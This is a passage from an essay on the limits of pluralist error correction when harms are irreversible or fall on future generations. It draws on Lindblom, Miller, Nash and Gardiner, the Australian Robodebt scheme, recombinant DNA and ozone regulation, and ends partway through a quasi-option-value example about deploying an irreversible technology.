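# Future generations, irreversible AI harms and the limits of pluralist error correction

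## How losers in pluralist politics get decisions reversed

Pluralism, in political science, is the view that democratic policy results from competition and bargaining among many organized groups, none of which governs alone. Pluralists do not expect the first bargain to be wise or even fair. Much of their confidence in democracy rests on the ability of people hurt by a decision to complain, organize, find allies and get it changed. A country where this works reasonably well can survive many bad decisions.

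Pluralist error correction works only if the people who lose a decision are around to object while there is still time to change it. Some decisions fall mostly on future generations, meaning people not yet born when others decide, which excludes children alive today. Some are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo them or that undoing them would be too expensive or too slow to help the people harmed. One irreversible outcome is lock-in, a state in which people can no longer displace the rulers, values or institutions they live under. People who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry about both lock-in and human extinction, among other outcomes, and it is unclear who would correct the error after either one. This section first describes how correction works among living people, to show what would be lost.

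### Policy as a series of repairs

The economist and political scientist Charles Lindblom opened *The science of "muddling" through* (1959) with an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. A conscientious administrator might rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, then rate every possible policy by how much of each it would deliver. Lindblom thought this hopeless for any large problem. *Assessing incrementalism*, a later review of the theory, describes the alternative he defended, in which administrators compare a few policies that differ only slightly, choose one, and keep revising it. The review also reports his remark that every important interest has a watchdog somewhere in the system.

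In *A Strategy of Decision* (1963), Lindblom and the philosopher David Braybrooke called this method disjointed incrementalism. Many participants make policy in small steps, with limited analysis and repeated correction. The method is serial because policy makers return to the same problem repeatedly, and remedial because they spend their effort on moving away from known ills and very little on designing an ideal. Harms that nobody considered at first become problems that policy makers have to deal with later.

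In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) explains how a neglected harm gets back onto the agenda. Decision makers, he argues, treat each choice as one in a succession, attend to only a few of the values at stake, and neglect important consequences. He does not fault them for this as long as someone else deals with what they neglect. His example is a president who wants a much larger highway program for the sake of defense, lighter traffic and economic development. The president's advisers ignore the effect on toll-road owners, on the balance of federal money between the states, on road deaths and on churchgoing. When the plan reaches Congress, spokesmen for the states and the toll roads get it modified. Years later, churchmen notice that too many people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to fight the trend, whether or not they know that the highway program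 caused it.

Lindblom calls this process partisan mutual adjustment. Many parties pursue their own aims and adapt to one another without a central coordinator. They may share no values or even agree that they face a common problem. Some ignore their effects on others and leave the others to cope. Some avoid any policy that would hurt a group able to retaliate. The rest try to manipulate each other, which is most of what losers do when they want a decision changed. They argue, preferably from the other side's own values. They bargain, which for Lindblom means exchanging threats and promises. They obstruct or injure their opponents directly. A group with no influence over another party can also work through an ally who has some, as when an interest group persuades the president to dismiss the head of an agency that stands in its way.

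He offered his claims for the process as hypotheses and asked for research to test them. The boldest is that any value a group considers important can become influential in policy making, and that influence somewhere is enough. Another is that a democracy keeps each group's consent to the system by conceding whatever the group demands in return, and that other groups can see when frustration becomes dangerous. He admitted that such demands sometimes become blackmail, "perhaps" in the fight against desegregation. That case is more troubling than his passing remark suggests, because white Southern politicians could demand concessions that harmed Black Southerners.

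A second gap in the account is that Lindblom does not distinguish harms that later adjustments can address from those they cannot. His list of consequences that highway planners neglect includes road deaths, demolished homes, toll-road profits and the sale of home furnishings. A later adjustment can affect toll-road profits and make roads safer for future drivers, but it cannot help the people who have already died on them.

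Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, separates Lindblom's critique of comprehensive planning from his argument for replacing it with incrementalism, and finds that the critique has held up well. One can accept all of that critique, including the point that planners cannot foresee most of what their policies will do, and still doubt that incrementalism will correct errors in time.

### Why losers accept defeat

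Lindblom explains how losers might win later, but he says less about why they should accept losing in the meantime. The political scientist Nicholas Miller takes up that question in *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983), which connects pluralism with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into group decisions. Social choice theorists had long worried about majority cycles. Suppose three voters rank three policies. The first ranks them x, y, z; the second y, z, x; and the third z, x, y. Two of the three voters prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so whichever policy is in force, a majority would replace it with another.

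Social choice theorists call this instability. Miller pointed out that it arises from essentially the same patterns of preference that pluralists credit with keeping democracies stable. He argued that shifting majorities are good for the system because they make defeats temporary. Losers may be part of a later majority, so they have a reason to stay inside the system and try again. In Grofman and Uhlaner's restatement, this instability implies another kind of stability, a general willingness to accept the basic "rules of the game".

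Miller (1992) later made part of this argument precise in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*. Call a voter a permanent loser if the majority goes against her on every pair of alternatives. The majority's ranking is then the reverse of hers, which still runs from top to bottom and so cannot contain a cycle. Therefore, if there is a cycle, there are no permanent losers. In the three-voter example, each voter gets her way on two of the three comparisons.

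If a population splits into two blocs of unequal size with exactly opposed rankings, every member of the smaller bloc is a permanent loser, outvoted on everything. When policies lie on a single line from left to right and each voter likes a policy less the further it is from her favorite, Miller proves that a permanent loser can exist only if more than half the voters have one end of the line as their first choice. The loser's first choice is then the opposite end. Real electorates rarely divide quite like this on every issue, but *Complexities of Majority Voting* notes that people worry about countries where "the majority" and "the minority" are racial, ethnic or religious groups, because majority rule then seems to divide the country into permanent winners and permanent losers and to undermine its own legitimacy.

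So some living minorities lose persistently, and Miller's argument is no comfort to them. It is also weaker than it looks for everyone else. In these proofs, "permanent" covers every pair of alternatives at a single moment, with preferences held fixed, and the proofs leave out how strongly people hold those preferences. A group could therefore win nine of every ten votes and always lose the one it cares about. Even when a majority favors reversing a decision, there is no guarantee that anyone will put the question to a vote, or that a reversal would restore what the losers lost.

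### What the losers need

Together, the two accounts describe a loop. A decision harms some people, whether or not anyone foresaw the harm. Those people discover the harm, organize or find an existing organization to take up their case, and put pressure on whoever has the power to change the decision. The decision makers then revise it or take some other step that offsets the harm. Lindblom's churchmen would have to settle for an offset, since the highway won't be removed. The loop depends on a next round, a later occasion on which those who lost from a decision can contest it and get it changed.

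Going through the loop and asking what each step requires of the losers gives five conditions.

1. They exist. Until there is someone for the decision to harm, there is no one with a grievance to press.
2. They learn of the harm. They can sometimes manage without knowing its cause, as the churchmen did, though it is hard to demand the reversal of a decision one has never heard of.
3. They can organize, or can reach people who will organize for them.
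4. They hold something that others want or fear losing. It may be votes, money, labor, a legal claim, the capacity to disrupt, or simply their consent.
5. The decision can still be changed.

These conditions must all hold at the same time. A person born after a decision is not excluded for that reason alone. Lindblom allowed for values that nobody acts on for a decade, and someone who grows up under a bad policy can fight it as well as anyone if it can still be revised. The problem arises when the first condition is met only once the fifth no longer holds.

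The five conditions do not guarantee a reversal, since a permanent minority can meet all of them and still lose. A policy can also improve when the conditions are not met, because other people may change it out of sympathy or because they face the same danger. The correction then depends on those people's motives, and the losers have no way to insist on it.

### Robodebt

An Australian welfare scheme that the press called Robodebt shows the whole error-correction loop. It was an automated system for finding and recovering overpaid benefits. It used fixed rules and simple arithmetic, with no machine learning.

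The government announced the measure in its 2015 budget and expected it to raise A$1.5 billion. The welfare agency was already comparing its records with tax data. This turned up roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated about 20,000 of the most serious. From July 2016 software did this work instead, and the government estimated that it could send 20,000 debt notices a week.

The software wrongly spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year, when entitlement to benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months with no earnings, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits, and so to owe money. Recipients had to prove otherwise, in some cases with payslips older than the tax office asks people to keep. By early January 2017 the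 agency had issued 169,000 notices.

Individuals found out quickly that the scheme affected them, since each debt notice gave a name and a sum. The notices did not explain how the agency had calculated the sum, but people compared stories, and journalists and welfare groups took them up. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that the scheme was under heavy criticism by the end of 2016. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, recommended that the agency reassess the debts. A Senate committee wanted the program put on hold. The government kept averaging incomes until November 2019. The commission examined the safeguards that might have stopped the scheme earlier, including government lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner, and concluded that they "did not or could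 not" do so.

Litigation did stop it. In February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, announced a challenge in the Federal Court, and later that year the law firm Gordon Legal brought a class action. The debtors had little money or public sympathy to bargain with, but they had a legal claim. The commission found that the method broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator. Government lawyers had advised as much before the scheme began. In November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the government agreed to court orders declaring the averaging unlawful, three years and four months after the software went into use.

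The money came back fairly soon after that. In May 2020 the government scrapped the scheme and promised to refund 470,000 debts in full. In November it settled the class action, on terms that TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* breaks down as more than A$720 million in refunds, A$400 million in cancelled demands and A$112 million in compensation, for 400,000 people. The compensation works out at an average of A$280 each. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. (Counts of those affected differ. Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims above 500,000.)

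The majority then changed, much as Miller's argument gives losers reason to hope. The Labor Party, which had called for a royal commission while in opposition, won the election of May 2022 and set one up that August. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported on 7 July 2023 and made 57 recommendations, including a clear route to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, publication of the rules and algorithms so that outside experts can examine them, and a body to audit such systems. Parliament apologized the next month. The inquiry also found evidence that led the plaintiffs to reopen their case, and the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. According to TRT World, this would bring the total to A$2.4 billion.

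Almost everything favored the losers here. There were hundreds of thousands of them, all alive at the start, and each had a letter stating what the government wanted. Australia has independent courts and competitive elections. Most of the damage was money the Treasury could repay. Even so, the third condition depended on an organization with public funding, and the commission recommended that the federal government bear in mind the public-interest role of legal aid when it next considers that funding. The second condition remains uncertain for any future scheme. In October 2025, the information commissioner's office reviewed 23 agencies authorized to automate decisions, and IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only four disclosed that they did so.

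Holding individuals to account took longer and achieved less. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared four other people and referred nobody for prosecution. Those cleared included Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme was planned and prime minister when it ended. Critics objected that the commission had heard witnesses in private, and Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* argued that this failed the public.

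Other losses could not be repaired. Felicity Button, a lead applicant in the class action, welcomed the new settlement but spoke of people who had suffered "irreparable damage". BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the commission found at least three known suicides that resulted from the scheme, and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". One of the dead was Rhys Cauzzo, who was 28. He took his own life in January 2017, about ten weeks after debt collectors began pursuing him over A$17,000. They had sent him six letters and called him 13 times. The New Daily (2023) reports that the agency later reduced the debt to zero.

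Cauzzo's mother and the mother of Jarrad Madgwick, who was 22, gave evidence to the commission on their sons' behalf. By then, families had been warning about the scheme for years. The commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister in charge, knew by July 2017 of at least two suicides in which relatives named the scheme as a factor. According to the news agency AAP, it criticised him for still not ordering a comprehensive review. The mothers' evidence helped to establish what had happened, and may protect people who get such letters in future. Cauzzo and Madgwick had both died before the government conceded in court that the averaging was unlawful.

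## Why people not yet born cannot bargain

A party's bargaining weight is the difference its presence makes to the terms the other parties accept. The people Robodebt pursued had some bargaining weight because they had a legal claim. Future generations have no weight in decisions made before they are born, even when nobody intends to exclude them.

People not yet born cannot vote, so a politician who ignores them loses no seats. MacKenzie (2013), in *Future Publics*, quotes Jörg Tremmel's remark that if everyone born in the next 200 years could vote on energy policy, they would form a huge majority for a quick shift to renewable sources. People not yet born also do no work, so they cannot strike. They own nothing, and although a living donor can leave money in trust for them, living trustees decide how to spend it.

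Information about harm is easier to overlook when the people affected cannot provide it. Robodebt's victims had their payslips as evidence, but people born in 2090 cannot testify now about their lives. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, notes that the living have to imagine future people's circumstances and interests, which she considers a rather poor substitute for deliberating with real people. People not yet born also cannot delay or disrupt anything, so nobody has to drop a policy for fear of their retaliation.

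Many living groups are nearly as weak as people not yet born, but a weak group can grow stronger, and its opponents may settle early because they expect it to. According to MacKenzie, living minorities can lobby, run media campaigns, go to court, found parties and protest. Women in many countries had no votes to trade, but they won the vote by petitioning and marching. Democracies usually remedy exclusion by extending the vote, but Thompson (2010) observes in *Representing Future Generations* that this cannot help future citizens, because they cannot be citizens now. People born in 2060 will have votes and money by 2090, but by then most of those who made the decisions of the 2020s will be dead.

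People not yet born cannot bargain with the living, even though the living already depend on them. The company that dug the Channel Tunnel counted on fares from passengers who did not yet exist, and governments sell long-term bonds expecting future taxpayers to repay them. If everyone learned that no more children would be born, much of this investment would stop. But supplying a benefit gives people bargaining power only if they can threaten to withdraw it, and the unborn cannot. At most, lenders need later taxpayers to be willing and able to pay, which they could be even if the living left them much worse off.

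### A bargain between two parties

The standard model of a bargain comes from the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Two parties can reach any of a range of outcomes if they agree. What each gets if they reach no bargain is the disagreement point. Write u for what a party gets from a deal and d for what it gets without one. Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains:

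(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

Nash justified multiplying the parties' gains by showing that only this rule meets these four conditions. The parties never choose a deal if another would be better for one and no worse for the other. If their positions are identical, they gain equally. Changing the units used to measure one party's payoff does not change the deal. Removing deals they would have rejected does not change it either.

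Suppose groups A and B can carry out a project that yields 100 for them to divide and imposes a loss of 300 on later people. Without an agreement there is no project, and both get 0. If A takes x, B takes 100 − x, and the product x(100 − x) is largest when x is 50. An even split gives a product of 2,500, while a 60/40 split gives 2,400. Now suppose A could earn 20 without a deal. The product becomes (x − 20)(100 − x), which is largest when x is 60, so A's alternative raises its share to 60 and leaves B with 40.

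Neither calculation includes the 300. In Nash's model, two negotiations with the same possible payoffs and the same disagreement point are the same problem, so the split would still be 50/50 if the cost to later people were 3 or 3 million. The deal even counts as efficient, because no other deal would help A without hurting B, although the project causes a net loss of 200. If A or B cared about the cost to later people, it would enter through their own payoffs, weighted by how much they cared.

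If the 300 fell instead on a third group of living people who could block the project, A and B would have to pay them at least 300 for their consent but would have only 100 to offer. A proxy, meaning a living person or body that acts in the name of future generations, might be given a similar veto, but would not personally bear the 300.

### Influence that runs one way

The people whom A and B burden will have projects of their own. In *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2022) describes what happens when every generation is in the position of A and B. He imagines a sequence of groups, G1, G2, G3 and so on, that never overlap in time. Each cares only about its own period and can affect later groups but not earlier ones. Each can also engage in what he calls front-loaded activities, which bring it modest benefits and impose severe burdens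 on later groups. Gardiner expects every group to do so, and he calls the result the tyranny of the contemporary.

Suppose each group gains 10 from its own activity and imposes a burden of 30 on every later group. The burdens accumulate, so G1 ends up with 10, G2 with −20 (its gain of 10 minus the burden of 30 from G1), G3 with −50 and G4 with −80. If every group had refrained, they would all be at 0. Yet G4 still does better by 10 if it carries on, because restraint would not reduce the burden of 90 it has inherited.

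Pollution across generations looks like a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of overpollution, in which all the parties would be better off if everyone held back, but each does better by polluting, whatever the others do. Living parties can often get out of such a dilemma. Trading partners can link pollution to trade, or agree on enforceable penalties, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, Gardiner (2006) gives two reasons why generations cannot. The first generation has no reason to hold back, because nobody polluted before it and it would gain nothing from general restraint. And the parties never coexist, so they cannot set up penalties or do each other favors.

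Gardiner's main example is climate change. He cites an estimate by David Archer that 17 to 33 percent of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the atmosphere after 1,000 years. Gardiner objects that analysts usually treat the problem as a dilemma among countries, as if each government represented both its present and future citizens. If governments mostly represent the living, an agreement that suits every government may still be bad for later generations. He suggests that the usual analysis may be popular partly because it is convenient for the living.

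Gardiner's model is deliberately bleak. Real generations overlap, and most people care about their descendants. This may reduce the burdens they pass on, but it does not enable later people to impose burdens on earlier ones in return.

Contract theories of justice face the same asymmetry. The essayist Joseph Addison wrote of an old college fellow who complained that he would "fain see Posterity do something for us", and some theories of justice come close to agreeing with him. David Hume thought that justice has a point only under certain conditions, including moderate scarcity, limited generosity and, on the usual reading, a rough equality of power. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He concluded that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice. Future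 generations are in an even weaker position because, unlike Hume's creatures, they cannot plead with us.

David Gauthier developed a modern version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that principles of justice settle how people divide the surplus they create by cooperating, and that no party should do worse than it would have done without the others. On this view, someone who can contribute nothing to the surplus has no claim on it. Gauthier hoped that overlap between generations would extend cooperation forward in time. Brian Barry objected that justice has to rest on impartiality instead of mutual advantage.

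John Rawls tried to remove bargaining power from the contract. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choose principles without knowing who they are or which generation they belong to. Barry saw that this was not enough, because nothing these people choose can change what their ancestors saved. A rule that requires saving therefore brings them no advantage unless they care about their successors. Rawls later asked them to choose the savings rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Thompson remarks that this is far from the self-interested reasoning Rawls began with. I think the revised principle is better, but it protects future people only as far as the living are willing to follow it.

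### Why democracies lean toward the present

The unborn cannot take part in a negotiation under any form of government, but Thompson argues that democracy has its own bias, which he calls presentism, toward laws that favor present over future generations. He finds at least four sources of this bias.

The most basic reason is that people want near benefits more than distant ones, and a responsive government turns that preference into law. Thompson distinguishes this from selfishness, since people also give too little weight to their own future interests.

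Thompson traces another part of the bias toward the present to an old argument for making representatives answer to their constituents: the people affected by a law are the best judges of it. John Stuart Mill wrote that each person is "the only safe guardian of his own rights and interests". Thompson adds that interest-group pluralism is inevitably oriented to the present because it relies on the demands of existing citizens. He describes pluralism as a way of aggregating preferences, which is a poor description of Lindblom's version, where groups persuade, threaten and trade. The criticism still applies to Lindblom, because only living people can do these things.

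Limited terms also make politicians want results before they leave office. Thompson thinks this is true even, or especially, of the well-intentioned ones. The turnover of majorities that Miller valued also gives each majority less reason to care what harm its policies will do in 50 years.

Thompson's remaining source is the favor modern democracies show to older people. His example is US Social Security, which creates tax obligations for children who cannot expect a proportionate return. This complaint applies to living children as much as to the unborn, and today's children will eventually get to vote on it.

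He does not think presentism is all bad, because democracies are less likely than other governments to sacrifice a whole generation to a distant utopia. So he proposes a modest remedy, in which the living act as trustees of the democratic process but not of everything later people might want.

MacKenzie thinks critics overstate the case against democracy. He argues that the absence of future people matters only for decisions whose effects outlast everyone now alive, and that democracy can change what voters want through debate as well as count what they already want. The philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy reports in *Democracy and Future Generations*, on the Blog of the APA, that democracies provide better for future generations than autocracies do in forest preservation, fiscal sustainability and early education. This is a correlation, and democracies differ from autocracies in many other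 ways, including wealth, but it suggests that abolishing elections would not help.

Setälä is less optimistic about bargaining. She thinks elections and bargaining seem to amplify the neglect of future people, who can appear in political argument only as "statistical victims", with no names or faces to arouse sympathy. MacKenzie may be right that voters can learn to care about future people, but those people still depend on voters choosing to do so.

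### Whether later people would have a complaint

Even if people living in 2200 could send a delegate back to negotiate, it is hard to say what the delegate could complain about.

The difficulty is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A large policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. These changes spread until, after a century or two, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under a different policy. Suppose a country uses up its natural resources, and people 200 years later have poorer lives that are still well worth living. If the country had conserved its resources, those people would never have been born, so the policy has not made any of them worse off than they would otherwise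 have been.

The same reasoning changes the meaning of the 300 in the project that A and B agreed on. If the project affects who is born, it may be that no later person loses anything. The 300 then measures how much worse off later people are than the different people who would have lived in their place. (Some harms escape the problem. A badly sealed drum of waste may poison someone who would have been born anyway.)

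How to judge this depends on what makes an outcome bad. On the simplest person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. This seems to imply that depletion is no worse than conservation, which few people can believe. An impersonal view compares how well lives go, whoever lives them, so depletion is worse and the 300 counts in full.

Many philosophers try to preserve the idea that we owe something to future people themselves. González-Ricoy describes one approach, which assigns rights to future people as human beings in general, whoever they turn out to be. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, report another widely held view, that we owe it to people not to bring them into existence below some decent threshold or in conditions that violate their rights. On this view, someone born into misery has a complaint, but someone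 who lives comfortably where a richer person might have lived instead does not.

Impersonal views also have problems. Thompson objects that if total welfare is what matters, we should keep adding people as long as their lives are worth living at all, even if everyone's standard of living falls greatly. He also doubts that an abstract total would motivate voters, who respond more readily to the thought of making somebody worse off.

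Extinction is a different case, because it leaves no later people to be worse off. People who hold any person-affecting view can condemn a sudden extinction because it would kill everyone alive. But on the simplest such view, bringing a happy person into existence is neither good nor bad in itself, so no one loses anything if the lives that would have followed never happen. If everyone freely chose to have no children and humanity died out peacefully, the only objection on this view would be to the effects on people already living.

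The replies that work for depletion do not help much with extinction. We may owe future people decent conditions if they exist, whoever they are, but that duty does not require us to make sure that anyone exists. Barrett and Schmidt ask, "To whom have we acted unjustly if none come to exist?" They also point out that impersonal theories of justice face a problem. If our only duty were to prevent injustice, extinction would fulfill it, since there is no injustice without people. They expect many readers to take this as a reason to reject such a duty.

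On impersonal views that value future lives, extinction would be an enormous loss. Barrett and Schmidt cite a conservative estimate of 10¹⁴ expected future people, or more than 10,000 for each person alive today. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he saw it between the two wars, because only the second ends human history. Someone who cares only about effects on actual people would agree with the majority. Both wars are wrong on either view, and the views differ mainly on how much the living should give up to reduce a small risk of extinction.

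## What changes when a decision cannot be undone

Extinction would leave nobody to object to it, and people can agree on this even if they disagree about how bad extinction would be. Later people could still object to other harms, but whether objecting helps depends on whether anyone can still undo the decision by then.

American farmers' use of arsenic did some harm that later people could stop and some that they could not. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), two political scientists who had worked for Lindblom at Yale, tell the story in *Averting Catastrophe*. Farmers took up inorganic insecticides in the 1860s, and the most popular ones contained arsenic. In 1919 Boston's health department began seizing apples and pears from the western states, some with more than 20 times the residue accepted in world commerce. Late in 1925 a British family fell ill from arsenic on imported American apples.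 British newspapers ran nearly a thousand cartoons, articles and editorials about it, and the government threatened to ban American produce altogether. American shippers then limited the arsenic on fruit for export. Arsenic on fruit sold at home fell more slowly and stayed above the British limit because the farm lobby was strong in Congress.

Many of the people eating that fruit were not yet born when farmers began using arsenic, but they still had a chance to have the practice corrected. The harm was reversible because growers could wash the fruit and wait longer between spraying and harvest, so the next crop would be cleaner. The British fared better than the Americans because they could close their market to the fruit.

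Spraying left arsenic in the soil. By the 1920s some orchards held up to 600 parts per million, more than 40 times the natural level, and newly planted trees struggled to survive. In the 1980s arsenic from old spraying was still causing rice plants to abort in parts of the Mississippi Valley. Rice farmers there could vote, sue and lobby, but a new law on spraying would not have cleaned their fields. This harm is irreversible but survivable. Its victims may win compensation or help with growing something else, and they may stop others from repeating the mistake. Since the people who sprayed the fields are dead, any compensation has to come from the victims' contemporaries.

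The table applies the five conditions for correction to people born after a decision.

| What correction requires | Reversible harm | Irreversible but survivable harm | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| They exist | Yes, in time | Yes, in time | No |
| They learn of the harm | Possible | Possible | No |
| They can organize | Possible | Possible, except under some kinds of lock-in | No |
| They hold something others want or fear losing | Possible | Possible, except under some kinds of lock-in | No |
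| The decision can still be changed | Yes | No | No |

Lock-in belongs in the middle column, though for a different reason from arsenic. People living under an entrenched regime may know exactly what would undo it but be unable to organize, or have nothing the rulers need. Extinction might also be slow. If people gradually became infertile, the last of them could protest for decades, perhaps long after protest could help.

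Reversible harm can still be bad. If someone born in 2060 under an unjust law gets it repealed in 2085, they will have lived under it for 25 years.

### Why trial and error fails for some technologies

Morone and Woodhouse share Lindblom's confidence in learning from mistakes, but they give four reasons why it works badly for some environmental hazards.

Errors are harder to correct when a trial is very large. A trial of a new fuel or chemical may cover the whole planet, putting billions of people at risk and leaving no unaffected country for comparison. Some mistakes are also partly or wholly irreversible, such as contaminating an aquifer that takes centuries to regenerate. Evidence of harm often arrives late. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took some 25 years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. There are also too many possible hazards to watch.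 American companies were using more than 60,000 chemicals in the 1980s, and regulators lacked the information to judge which deserved attention first.

Late evidence and sheer numbers both make it hard for people to learn that something is harming them. If the harm is irreversible, what they learn is of limited use. According to Morone and Woodhouse, trial and error works well if people can bear the consequences of a mistake and get intelligible evidence of it fairly promptly. An annual budget usually meets both requirements, but nuclear waste disposal may not produce such evidence for thousands of years.

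Political scientists had already raised similar doubts. Organization theorists used to recommend decentralization, disjointed incrementalism and market-like coordination as rational ways to handle complex problems. Lustick (1980), in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, replied that the value of disjointed incrementalism depends on the problem, and set out four conditions that make it less useful for coping with uncertainty.

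In the same year, the British historian of science David Collingridge described the dilemma of control. People can still control a technology while it is new, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

The losers' position therefore gets worse over time. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that as a technology spreads, more groups gain an interest in keeping it. Its makers, investors and users have often organized before its victims know that they are victims. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that would be easy to correct. Genus and Stirling list several methods, including keeping several technical options open, building systems out of many small units instead of a few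 very large ones, and making performance less sensitive to error. This flexibility costs money, and the people who pay for it may never need it.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* also argues that later experience has been better than the dilemma suggests. New technologies often have familiar side effects, so a regulator who has never seen a particular factory process can still recognize its pollutants. Collingridge thought nuclear power was the clearest case of his dilemma, yet its safety record has been good. The article reports zero projected deaths from the radiation released at Three Mile Island, and about 35 early deaths and some 4,000 projected cancer deaths from Chernobyl. For comparison, it cites an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in the United States in 2010.

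Regulators have often let a problem grow and then caught up with it, as they did with car exhaust. The article counts this as success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible change occurs in the meantime. It also finds that control is hardest when the mechanism of harm is newly identified, when the risk depends heavily on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology consists of diffuse and weakly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI systems plausibly raise all three difficulties at once.

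### How regulators avoided catastrophe anyway

Morone and Woodhouse began their research assuming that the United States had regulated risky technologies badly. They examined toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, ozone depletion and global warming, and were surprised by how intelligent the regulatory process was. None of these had caused a catastrophe in the country. They attributed this partly to luck and partly to consequences that had yet to appear, but also to five strategies they identified.

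Regulators protected against the worst outcome, for example by having reactors built to withstand mistakes. They tended to be cautious while the size of a danger was unknown. They tested for harm where they could instead of waiting for victims, and they learned from the mishaps that happened anyway. They set priorities because they could not study everything. They did not use all of these strategies well in any case, but they came closest with research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another.

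In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg proposed to insert DNA from a virus that can cause tumors in animals into a common human gut bacterium. Some of his colleagues worried that a laboratory worker might catch the altered bacterium and start an epidemic of an unknown disease. Berg canceled the experiment. In 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to put off the experiments that seemed most hazardous, and they did so voluntarily. An international conference at Asilomar, California, drew up safety guidelines the following year, and the National Institutes of Health, which funds most such research in the United States, issued its own version in June 1976.

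The NIH banned six types of experiment and graded the rest by hazard. The riskier ones had to take place in laboratories with air locks, decontamination systems and shower rooms. Researchers also had to use weak bacteria that would probably die if they escaped. The public was still worried. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, wanted to protect residents from "anything that would crawl out of the laboratory", and members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977 to regulate the research.

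Meanwhile scientists tested the fears one at a time. They fed volunteers up to ten billion of the standard laboratory bacteria, which all died within days. They checked 64 laboratory workers over two years and never recovered the bacteria from their stools. In an experiment designed to produce a dangerous organism, they put the DNA of a virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and much less often than the virus alone did. Critics pointed out that this combination had still created a new route of infection. Most scientists were satisfied, however. Congress passed none of the bills, and by the spring of 1982 the NIH no longer prohibited any category of experiment.

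There is reason to suspect self-interest, because scientists wanted to get on with their work and the NIH both funded and regulated the research. Morone and Woodhouse think self-interest played some part but is not enough to explain the outcome, since the Atomic Energy Commission had the same double role and experts still disagreed about reactors for decades. They put more weight on the nature of the risk. Researchers could contain mistakes and test feared harms on a few mice, so they got much of the evidence that would otherwise have come from an epidemic. Regulators could then proceed by trial and error in reasonable safety.

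Ozone was harder because the trial was already under way and covered the whole atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that fluorocarbons, used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the layer that filters out ultraviolet light. These gases can take ten years to reach the upper atmosphere and up to a century to break down. Natural variation would hide the damage until about 5 percent of the ozone was gone. Scientists had to check the theory indirectly, for instance by measuring hydrochloric acid at high altitude. The United States banned most fluorocarbon sprays in 1978 without direct evidence of any ozone loss.

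Estimates of the ozone loss that CFCs would cause fell and then rose again as research continued. Reports from the National Research Council put the eventual loss at about 16.5 percent in 1979 and at only 2 to 4 percent in 1983. By 1985 some scientists again estimated about 15 percent, if CFC use kept growing. That same year British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss over Antarctica that the models had not predicted. A government that had taken the 1983 figure as final would have relaxed shortly before the Antarctic loss was reported.

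How reassuring the overall record is depends on the danger. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 1 percent a year, a country would have had about a two-in-three chance of getting through 40 years without one. The record is even weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to study how regulators failed to prevent it. Morone and Woodhouse also left out military technologies, which they thought almost surely had greater potential for catastrophe. Their method for dangerous technologies is to make mistakes survivable first and then learn by trial and error. This requires some form of containment that people can trust before the learning starts.

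### What waiting is worth

Economists can put a price on the chance to correct a decision. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* showed that an irreversible choice has an extra cost when better information is coming, because someone who has already made the choice cannot use the information. Arrow and Fisher, who were writing about the development of natural areas, called the extra value of keeping a choice open when people will know more later "quasi-option value".

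Suppose a government is deciding whether to let companies deploy a new technology that nobody can withdraw once it is in use. Deploying it now yields 10 immediately and later either a further 40, with probability 0.8, or a loss of 100, with probability 0.2. If the government waits, it gives up the 10 but learns which outcome to expect.

Deploy now: 10 + (0.8 × 40) − (0.2 × 100) = 22

Wait, and deploy only if the news is good: 0.8 × 40 = 32

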